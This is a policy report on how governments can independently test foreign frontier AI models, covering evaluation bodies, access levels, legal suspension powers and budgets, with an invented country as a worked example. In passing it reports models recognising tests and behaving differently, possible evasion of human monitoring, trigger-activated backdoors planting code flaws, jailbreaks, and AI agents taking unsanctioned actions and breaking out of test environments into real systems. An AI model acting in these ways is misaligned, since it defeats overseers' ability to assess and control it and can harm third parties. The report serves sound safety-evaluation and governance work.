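# National capacity to test frontier AI models independently, and legal powers to suspend them

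## Why governments want to test foreign AI models themselves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, but people use them almost everywhere. Most governments therefore deal with imported models, which are used at home but whose developers answer to another state. This is true even of Britain, which has one of the world's leading centres for testing AI. American and Chinese firms develop most frontier models outside the UK's jurisdiction, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on the two countries as unavoidable and recommends ways for smaller states to gain more control while remaining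 dependent.

A government whose country uses foreign AI models needs the ability to find out what a model can do and the legal power to restrict or suspend one that proves too dangerous. Without its own testers, it has to rely mainly on what the developer chooses to publish about a model's dangers.

How a model reaches its users affects both tasks. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds the weights can run it. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can alter the model, slow it down or switch it off for everyone. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A government can therefore test it without asking permission, but nobody, including the developer, can recall the copies. Chinese developers release a growing number of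 open-weight models, and the Commons committee expects them to spread faster because they cost little.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of properties relevant to safety. Capability evaluations measure how much harm a model could do or help someone do. Testers might ask it to break into a simulated computer network, solve problems in a hazardous area of biology, or copy itself to another machine, and then score how far it gets. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister's statement to Parliament, cited results from such tests of hacking ability. From late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models could finish reliably became twice as long every five months, and the newest models had improved much faster than that.

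A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have done too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to get a model to show the most it can do. The score may also reflect evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is probably being tested and behaves differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy.

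Safeguard evaluations test the refusals, filters and account checks that developers use to stop misuse. Testers act as attackers, looking for a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) and recording how much effort it took and what it unlocked. Safeguard and capability evaluations can lead to quite different assessments of the same model. A developer may reasonably sell access to a very capable model behind strong safeguards, but if it released the model's weights to the public, users could remove many of those safeguards.

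### Three evaluation bodies

An evaluation body is a government organisation that tests AI models. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (*Machinery of Government changes*). AISI is not a regulator, and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out certifying systems as safe or taking responsibility for release decisions.

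The US Department of Commerce set up a counterpart in the same period, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mandate leans towards national security. CAISI is not a regulator either, and it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The EU AI Office is a regulator that the European Commission created within its own administration in 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can first enforce these powers in 2026.

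People who want governments to test models disagree about whether the testers should also regulate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly opposes making AISI a regulator because the change would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Without a regulator's powers, however, AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

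The Commons committee says goodwill does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and public testers disagree about a risk. The last looks hardest to fix by persuasion, because a company that lends its model to a friendly laboratory has not promised to follow the laboratory's advice. The British government may be starting to agree that goodwill is not enough. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, the government tabled a clause in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

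### What developers disclose, and why it may not be enough

Developers publish three main kinds of safety information. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests, their results and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities would concern it and what precautions it would take if its models reached them. Incident reports describe things that went wrong, such as a model that got out of its test environment.

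Much of this began as a voluntary practice. The British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. California made part of the practice compulsory in 2025 with its SB 53 law, a pared-down successor to a bill its governor had vetoed. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

The material that companies publish is valuable, and some of it embarrasses them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* discusses that incident alongside one that Meta reported in August. A government that relies on such material still has three reasons to worry.

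Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) objects that developers control what gets tested, how, and what the public hears about it. Scale sells evaluations and stands to gain from this argument, but Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made much the same case in 2023. It found no common standard of quality or consistency in developers' own safety work, and noted that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments can run some national-security tests, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, testing whether a model helps with a weapon may require classified details of how the weapon works. Importing countries also have concerns that a foreign developer may never have checked, such as whether a model's refusals hold up in Finnish, or what the model can do against the software that runs their railways.

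Developers also control the timing of access and disclosure. When Anthropic limited the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as able to write working hacking tools, it also decided which organisations got time to prepare. Scale accepts that this may have been responsible but argues that a private company should not make that choice. A system card published on launch day reaches most governments no earlier than it reaches the model's first users. Developers can also revise their safety frameworks whenever they like. Rost gives the example of Anthropic's May 2025 revision, which some outside observers saw as a weakening and which no outside body had the power to contest.

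The developer also has a financial interest in the result. A finding of serious danger can delay a launch while competitors go ahead, which is presumably why DSIT wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". But a developer can also benefit from alarming claims about its model, because they advertise the model's power. RUSI notes that some observers saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Someone who reads only the system card has little way to tell whether the company has understated or exaggerated a danger.

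Defenders of disclosure reply that a model's developers know it best, because they hold the weights and training records and have usually spent months with it before an outsider sees it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, accepts that frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise and defends a scheme in which they design their own precautions and publish the evidence while public bodies check the claims. The checking may be the weak part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a state can have the authority to check a claim but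 no routine for doing so. *Trust but Verify* also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Developers also point out that they already have outsiders test their models. For example, the security firm Irregular was testing a Meta model when a configuration error let the model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in somebody else's service, the incident Meta reported in August. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. In December 2026, those three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that it sets no deadline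 for the auditors to finish.

Outside audits answer part of the objection, because a competent auditor can catch errors that the developer missed or preferred not to see. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and unless the contract sets other terms, the developer probably decides how much of the result a foreign ministry can read.

So far, an importing government would find few American test results that it could use in place of its own. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how results would be reported. According to RUSI, a classified threshold determines which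 models the US government previews. Close allies may get more access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", wording that suggests even Britain's access depends partly on Washington.

Government testing does not replace the developer's own, but it gives a government a second assessment of the risk, by people who do not profit from the launch and can examine the questions that matter to that country. DSIT acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work. Government testers also have accidents. According to Narayan's statement, AISI was among the organisations that reported incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

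### From access to compliance

A government's own test of a foreign model protects people only if someone can act on the result. An evaluation body must get access to the model, test it and report a finding. Someone with authority must then decide what to do and issue an order, and the developer, or whoever supplies the model locally, must comply.

Norvia is an invented country with eight million people and no large AI company. Its hospitals use a hosted American model to sort referrals, and the health ministry hears that a jailbreak makes the model give competent help with breaking into hospital networks. The ministry asks Norvia's evaluation body to investigate.

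The body has only an ordinary paid account, so the provider's automated checks may flag its questions as an attack and close the account at once. It needs a higher access level, meaning more of the model to see and use. Access levels range from questions and answers only to full weights and internal documents. Pre-release access would help even more, because the body could test the model before the hospitals signed up. Even if the developer agrees to help, testers who don't understand hospital networks may fall back on a public benchmark, fail to elicit the model's full abilities, and wrongly report that the risk is low. If they test well but write up the result as "elevated risk", the ministry's lawyers cannot match that phrase to the trigger, the legal condition that an authority must meet before it may issue an order.

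Even a clear finding can go unused for weeks while the health and interior ministries each wait for the other to decide. When a minister does act, the only available statute may cover medical devices, and a court may rule that a general-purpose model is not one. Or the order may be legally sound but addressed to a company with no office or assets in Norvia, while the hospitals keep using the model through a reseller in a third country. In each case, five links could work perfectly and the hospitals would be no safer. Britain is in a somewhat similar position. AISI's testing has an international reputation, but the Commons committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in the country's framework.

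A government can order a developer to throttle a model, which limits its speed, computing power or number of users, or to suspend it, which makes it unavailable for a time to some or all users. The effect of an order depends largely on which state gives it. The developer's home state has power over the company, its staff and often its servers, so it can make a hosted model unavailable worldwide. In the United States, the Commerce Department can act quickly under export law by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a given export. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for every customer.

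An importing state can usually act only on what lies within its borders, such as a local subsidiary, resellers, network operators and its own public contracts. If it suspends a hosted model, the model keeps running elsewhere, and determined users at home may regain access. It also has to plan for suspensions it did not order. When the US government acted in June, users in allied countries also lost both models, and their governments faced a sudden failure of supply.

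## Getting access to a model made abroad

Norvia's evaluation body has only an ordinary paid account, which is one of several ways a government can get access to a foreign model. A government can also download the weights if the developer has published them, sign a voluntary agreement, attach conditions to public contracts or hosting, share an ally's access, or make a legal demand. These routes differ in cost, speed, and how easily the developer can close them. They also differ in how much of the model they let testers see, which largely determines what the testers can find.

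### How much access a test needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common way to describe evaluators' access, as a combination of model access, model information and evaluation time.

The most limited form of pre-release access is black-box access, where testers send prompts and read the outputs. It can include versions the public never gets, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also let testers see the model's written reasoning and switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets testers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. White-box access lets testers read and change the model's internal states as it runs.

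Grey-box access helps partly because it lets testers better estimate how often a model gives rare, dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who ask 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though a product with millions of users might produce it every day. With log-probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each next word or word fragment is, testers can estimate the frequency of such answers from far fewer samples.

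Model information covers the training data, the deployed system's settings and tools, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A company can disclose each of these in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. In a minimal disclosure about its own tests, a company might say only that an outsider's findings do not contradict its results, as OpenAI once told the independent evaluator METR. A comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts, which could show whether a low score came from a real limit in the model or a poor test.

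Evaluators often get very little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, testers can run public benchmarks and standard attacks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

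Charnock and colleagues combine the three elements into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box access before release; versions from several points in training; a helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on testers' own data; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to internal states and training signals; fine-tuning towards any goal testers define; direct access to the filters |
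| **Training data** | Excluded sources; topics with both harmless and harmful uses; fields covered in fine-tuning and safety training; the model's intended behaviour | Nothing further | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| **Deployment** | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
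| **Developer's own tests** | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; results of safeguard tests |
| **Safeguards** | A list of safeguards; the filters' design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

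The paper describes AL1 as suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test result. It suggests that frontier companies could already offer AL2. Its account of current practice is based on public documents, so some companies may give government testers more access than it reports.

The same reasoning suggests that testers at each access level could miss particular dangers. At AL1, they could miss a model's ability to guide someone through growing a dangerous virus, if that ability appeared only after further training on specialist material. The helpful-only version would answer without refusing, but badly, and testers who couldn't fine-tune it would not learn how little training it needed to answer well.

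Testing at AL2 could miss a coding model's ability to plant security flaws when given a hidden trigger, such as the name of a particular ministry. Testers can't try every phrase, and they would struggle to search for the trigger without full access to the model's internals.

Even at AL3, testers could miss a model's ability to evade human monitoring, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Rost points out that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

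### Downloading open weights

An evaluation body can start work on an open-weight model the day it is released. It has to pay for computing hardware and skilled staff, but the developer can't watch the tests or cut them short. CAISI, which the US government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists searching rival states' models for backdoors among the centre's duties, and open weights make that much easier.

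Testers who download an open model get the same access to the model itself as they would at AL3. White-box methods have proved most useful on open models, and when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one. But testers may get less information about the model than even AL1 provides, because the developer doesn't have to explain what data it used or how it tested the model.

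Testers also can't learn much about the developer's hosted version from downloaded weights, since that version may run behind extra filters. They get the weights when everyone else does, so a bad finding comes too late to stop the release. And a company that publishes one model's weights can keep its next model closed.

### Buying access as a customer

A paid account is just as quick to obtain once a model is on sale, and usually costs less than running a large model. Norvia's testers could start the same afternoon, but they would then run into the provider's precautions against criminals.

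Providers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce attack code, but testing safeguards may require both. A government body that does so breaks a contract, which would be awkward if it later wanted to rely on the results in court. If the provider bans the account partway through, the testers could open new ones under other names, but that would breach the terms again and probably ruin any chance of a friendlier arrangement.

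Filters cause a different problem for capability tests. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have done the task, and an ordinary customer can't get a version without safeguards to find out. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make, may leave evaluators with too few results for statistical confidence. Providers can also update or withdraw a model, after which outsiders can't repeat the original test.

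An ordinary account is useful even to a body with deeper access, because testers who use one meet the same filters as everybody else. They can check whether the product refuses dangerous requests in the local language, or whether a jailbreak circulating online works.

Some companies offer security specialists more permissive access. RUSI cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and notes that researchers have complained of not knowing what kind of access they have. Foreign governments can't count on joining such programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the White House must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, although the White House calls participation voluntary. Some models are not on sale abroad at all. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 only for a set of US organisations.

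### Voluntary agreements

Government testing of unreleased models has so far relied mostly on developers' consent. The American arrangements began in 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

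On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow testing before and after release and support work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The department had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called those partnerships "ongoing".

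The public knows little about the American terms beyond such announcements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website within a week. By November, CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

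Britain has been more open about its terms. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and lasts 36 months. It does not define priority access, set how many days before release access begins or mention versions without safeguards, so outsiders can't tell which access level it provides. A separate research memorandum covers shared data and ideas and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

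A minister's parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), confirms that Britain has also published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft has agreements with both AISI and CAISI. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on testing methods and safeguards, but gives no details of when or how deeply either body may examine a model.

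AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CAISI's figure is for evaluations rather than models, so the two figures don't show which body has done more. In January 2026 the minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He or she declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

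Testers sometimes get deep access under these vague terms. To test the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, AISI used helpful-only versions and read the reasoning of the company's safety monitor, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two more in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user or take remote control of a session. Its trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. Developers agree to such arrangements partly because they get expert testing.

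Access under an agreement costs a government little money, but it takes time to negotiate and requires testers whom the company trusts. The tests can be fast, and sometimes have to be, because the developer sets the launch date. The developer can also withhold any model from the testers.

The developer's home government can also interfere with access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in early September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI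 Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026) reports a second refusal by Anthropic within a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The White House reversed its request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as permission for developers to share models early, which leaves them free to decline. Britain had no legal claim to the models before or after the reversal.

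### Public contracts, hosting and allies

A government that buys AI services can make testing a condition of the contract. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a condition is easy to write, but a supplier may raise its price or decline to bid, and Norvia may be too small a customer to be worth the supplier's effort. The government may also have to wait until a contract is renewed to add the condition.

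Unlike a voluntary memorandum, a contract binds the supplier for its term. But it normally covers the product the state is buying, so testers may never see a more capable model the company sells to others or keeps for itself. Britain has kept testing and purchasing separate, at least formally. Under its memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for public contracts.

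A country with cheap power and land could bargain in a similar way, by letting a foreign developer build or rent data centres there in return for access to its models. This would probably be slow, since the servers may take years to arrive. The developer could also choose another country. Hosting the servers would not by itself let testers inspect a model, because the data centre's owner may hold no key to the weights. The developer would also have to agree to give access.

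Countries with less to offer can turn to an ally. The British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share model access, research and expert staff, according to AISI. Newer partnerships may be more modest. Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026, and the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* lists joint work on evaluation practice and the sharing of research findings and information on capabilities. Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so information about how to test may have been as useful to it as access to a model.

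Using an ally's test results costs little, and a summary could arrive within days of a test. But the ally may have promised the developer confidentiality, and may hold back findings that bear on its own security. AISI shares information particularly closely with Britain's security partners, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament, and Norvia may not be one of them. The tests would also be designed around the ally's concerns rather than Norvia's. AISI, for example, has no particular reason to test a model against the software in Norvian hospitals. And when an ally loses access, as Britain did in September, it can no longer supply new results to the countries that rely on it.

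### Making a legal demand

A law can give an evaluation body the right to test a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. The EU AI Office has such a right under Article 92 of the AI Act. This route takes the longest to set up, because a government has to pass the law and build an authority that can use it, and a developer may contest the first demand in court.

The developer can't lawfully refuse a valid demand, but it can dispute how much access the law requires, or keep its model off that country's market. The risk of losing access to the model this way is greater for a small country than for the EU. The country may also be unable to demand access to models that a foreign developer hasn't released, if its law applies only to products on the market.

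RUSI reports that evaluators and companies have no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access means. A demand that lists fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a helpful-only version leaves less room for argument about the depth of access than a demand for adequate access. But a company can comply with every item and still be unhelpful. Its engineers know which tools and prompts bring out a model's best performance, and a court would find it hard to judge whether they had shared that knowledge fully. A government with legal powers may therefore still want a voluntary agreement.

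### Developers' objections to deep access

Developers have good reasons to worry about the security of their weights. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and white-box access might let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A helpful-only version could help a criminal carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked list of working jailbreaks could help many criminals. Companies also have trade secrets, such as how they choose their training data, and evaluators who work with several developers may accidentally pass knowledge between them.

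Government testers have given developers some grounds for concern. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs over four days in July 2026. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some reached real systems outside the test. AISI found no resulting harm, but the incidents showed the dangers of giving an agent internet access and credentials while its safeguards are reduced.

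Developers also complain about delay. Twenty business days is about a month, and a developer that waits that long may fall behind a competitor. The company also has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators. Meanwhile, its engineers may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may test a version that the company never releases.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries already use. A special interface can give testers many grey-box and some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log every file that testers open, set their accounts to expire and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Standard procedures and a single contact person at the company would reduce the delay. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that could protect both sides' secrets, are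 less ready for routine use. They still work too slowly on very large computations and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Testers can also work on the developer's premises, with escorts and a supervised document room. This may be the easiest way for a company to offer white-box access, because neither the weights nor the most sensitive documents leave the building. But the developer owns the machines and can record what the testers do, which may be unacceptable for national-security tests, where the questions can be secret. The American agreements allow for testing in classified settings, which are presumably easier to arrange when the testers and the developer are under the same government. A foreign evaluation body would have to decide which of its questions it was willing to let the company see.

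## Staffing, funding and equipping an evaluation body

An evaluation body needs its own staff, computers and buildings to keep its test questions secret or to test a model whose developer won't cooperate. Few governments have paid for all three.

### What a body needs of its own

People who can run and adapt frontier models are probably the hardest resource for an evaluation body to obtain. A large open-weight model doesn't fit on one server, so engineers have to spread it across several and keep them working together. Researchers then fine-tune the model to bring out its abilities, and write the software that lets it run commands and work as an agent. Without these people, the body can still send questions to a chatbot, but it will struggle to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a bad setup.

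The body also needs specialists in the dangers it tests for. An experienced hacker can see that a model's failed attack was one step from working, and a virologist can see that a convincing laboratory protocol would fail. Some of these specialists need security clearance because the tests draw on classified knowledge. Clearance can take months and often rules out foreign nationals, so a small country may be unable to use its best engineer on these tests.

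Secure rooms and networks have to contain AI agents as well as secrets. In the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament, including AISI's own, agents worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement. A test network should therefore have no route to the internet, or a narrow one that staff watch and can close. Existing government facilities may not be suitable. IFP, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2025 that high-security data centres prioritise confidentiality and controlled access, and that their designers did not have to plan for the performance and scale that AI requires.

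Test questions have to stay private because developers train models on much of the public internet. If a test is in the training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. The provider of a hosted model can see the questions, so testers may have to use the most sensitive ones only on models whose weights they have downloaded, unless the provider agrees not to keep records.

Finally, testers need to hear what goes wrong in ordinary use. If Norvia's hospitals, police and network operators had been required to report AI incidents to the evaluation body, the body might have learned of the hospital jailbreak earlier and tried to reproduce it. Britain doesn't have such a system yet, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's framework.

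A body with this staff, funding and equipment can test open-weight models without outside help, but those models are not quite the most capable. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Testers who can only use open-weight models therefore see new hacking abilities about half a year after they appear in closed models, though the delay may differ in other fields.

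### Budgets, staff and computing power

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | £66m a year (about $89m); a further £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m in fiscal year 2025 | No separate public figure for the evaluation unit |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | No public figure; "tiny" in November 2026 | 36 in the evaluation unit, July 2026 |
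| **Computing power** | Priority access to national computers worth over £1.5bn | No comparable public figure | No comparable public figure |
| **Pay** | About £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff in 2025 job advertisements | Main federal scale, which stopped a little above $190,000 in 2025 | EU staff scales |

The British budget and staff numbers come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself. They may be out of date, because the description still names an interim director, while de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors in November. The new £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not state how many years it covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts it to $161 million, and the dollar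 figure for AISI's annual budget uses the same rate. The £1.5 billion is the value of computers that AISI shares with other users, so it can't be compared with an annual budget.

The American centre has had far less money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, traces its funding. Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and in effect repeated the sum for 2025. The centre also won $10 million from a federal technology fund, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025 the fund had paid out almost 60% of the grant and got 20% back. The Senate was then proposing $6 million for 2026.

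A year later the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The EU has stronger legal powers than either country's testers but a smaller staff than AISI. Days before those powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The unit can draw on colleagues elsewhere in the AI Office and on outside contractors, but it would still be stretched if several developers released models in the same month.

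Frontier developers often pay senior researchers several times a government salary, which none of these bodies can match. AISI has still recruited well, with a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Interesting work and early access to models presumably make up for some of the difference in pay, so a body that offers neither would probably find hiring harder.

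Smaller institutes have to be more selective. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Australia's government announced A$29.9 million for its own in December 2025. India's national AI programme, approved in March 2024, set aside about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) for all its work on safe and trusted AI. On budgets of this size, an institute can test models in local languages or study one or two dangers closely, but it can't test every major release for cyber, biological and autonomous-agent risks.

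### A worked budget for Norvia

Suppose Norvia wants a body that can test six hosted models a year in depth, run the largest open-weight model itself and carry out one laboratory study. The staff cost per person below is Egan and colleagues' estimate. The other prices are round-number assumptions; a real budget would use suppliers' quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 40 people at $342,000 each | $13.7m |
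| **Fees for hosted models** | 6 models, 2,000 agent runs each, $500 a run | $6.0m |
| **Computing power for open weights** | 120 rented AI chips at $3 an hour, all year | $3.2m |
| **Secure rooms and test network** | Fixed allowance | $2.0m |
| **Laboratory work** | One trial with 60 participants at $25,000 each | $1.5m |
| **Private test tasks** | 500 new tasks at $2,000 each | $1.0m |
| **Total** | | **$27.4m** |

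Egan and colleagues estimate a cost of $342,000 per employee, based on a salary of $190,000 plus 30% for benefits and 50% for overheads. Norvian salaries may be lower, but the body would recruit in an international market. Its 40 staff might be 15 model researchers and engineers, 6 cyber specialists, 5 biologists and chemists, 5 people to run and secure the computers, 3 incident analysts, and 6 people for management, law and liaison.

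Providers of hosted models charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. If an agent reads and writes 50 million tokens in one long attempt to break into a simulated network, and a million tokens cost $10 on average, the attempt costs $500. A set of 100 such tasks, with 20 attempts at each, would cost $1 million per model. By comparison, 100,000 short questions would cost $5,000, at 5,000 tokens for each question and its answer.

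*Computing power for open weights.* Suppose the largest open-weight model has two trillion weights, each taking one byte of memory. The model then fills two terabytes. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory holds about a fourteenth of that, and running the model takes extra memory, so one copy would run comfortably on 24 chips. With 120 chips, the body could run five copies at once or do light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Retraining every weight by the usual methods takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 32 terabytes, and the 120 chips have only 17 terabytes. The body would have to rent more chips for the weeks that retraining takes.

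*Laboratory work.* Written tests can't fully show whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work. In a trial, half the participants would attempt harmless procedures with the model's help and half with only the internet, and the testers would compare how many in each group succeeded. The $25,000 covers each participant's pay, materials, supervision and laboratory time.

The total, about $3.40 for each of Norvia's eight million people, is less than a third of AISI's annual budget but nearly three times what Congress gave the American centre in 2025. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year for that centre, which would cover 100 staff, $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million of computing power. Norvia would spend a larger share on computing and model fees, mainly because its plan assumes long agent runs at full price.

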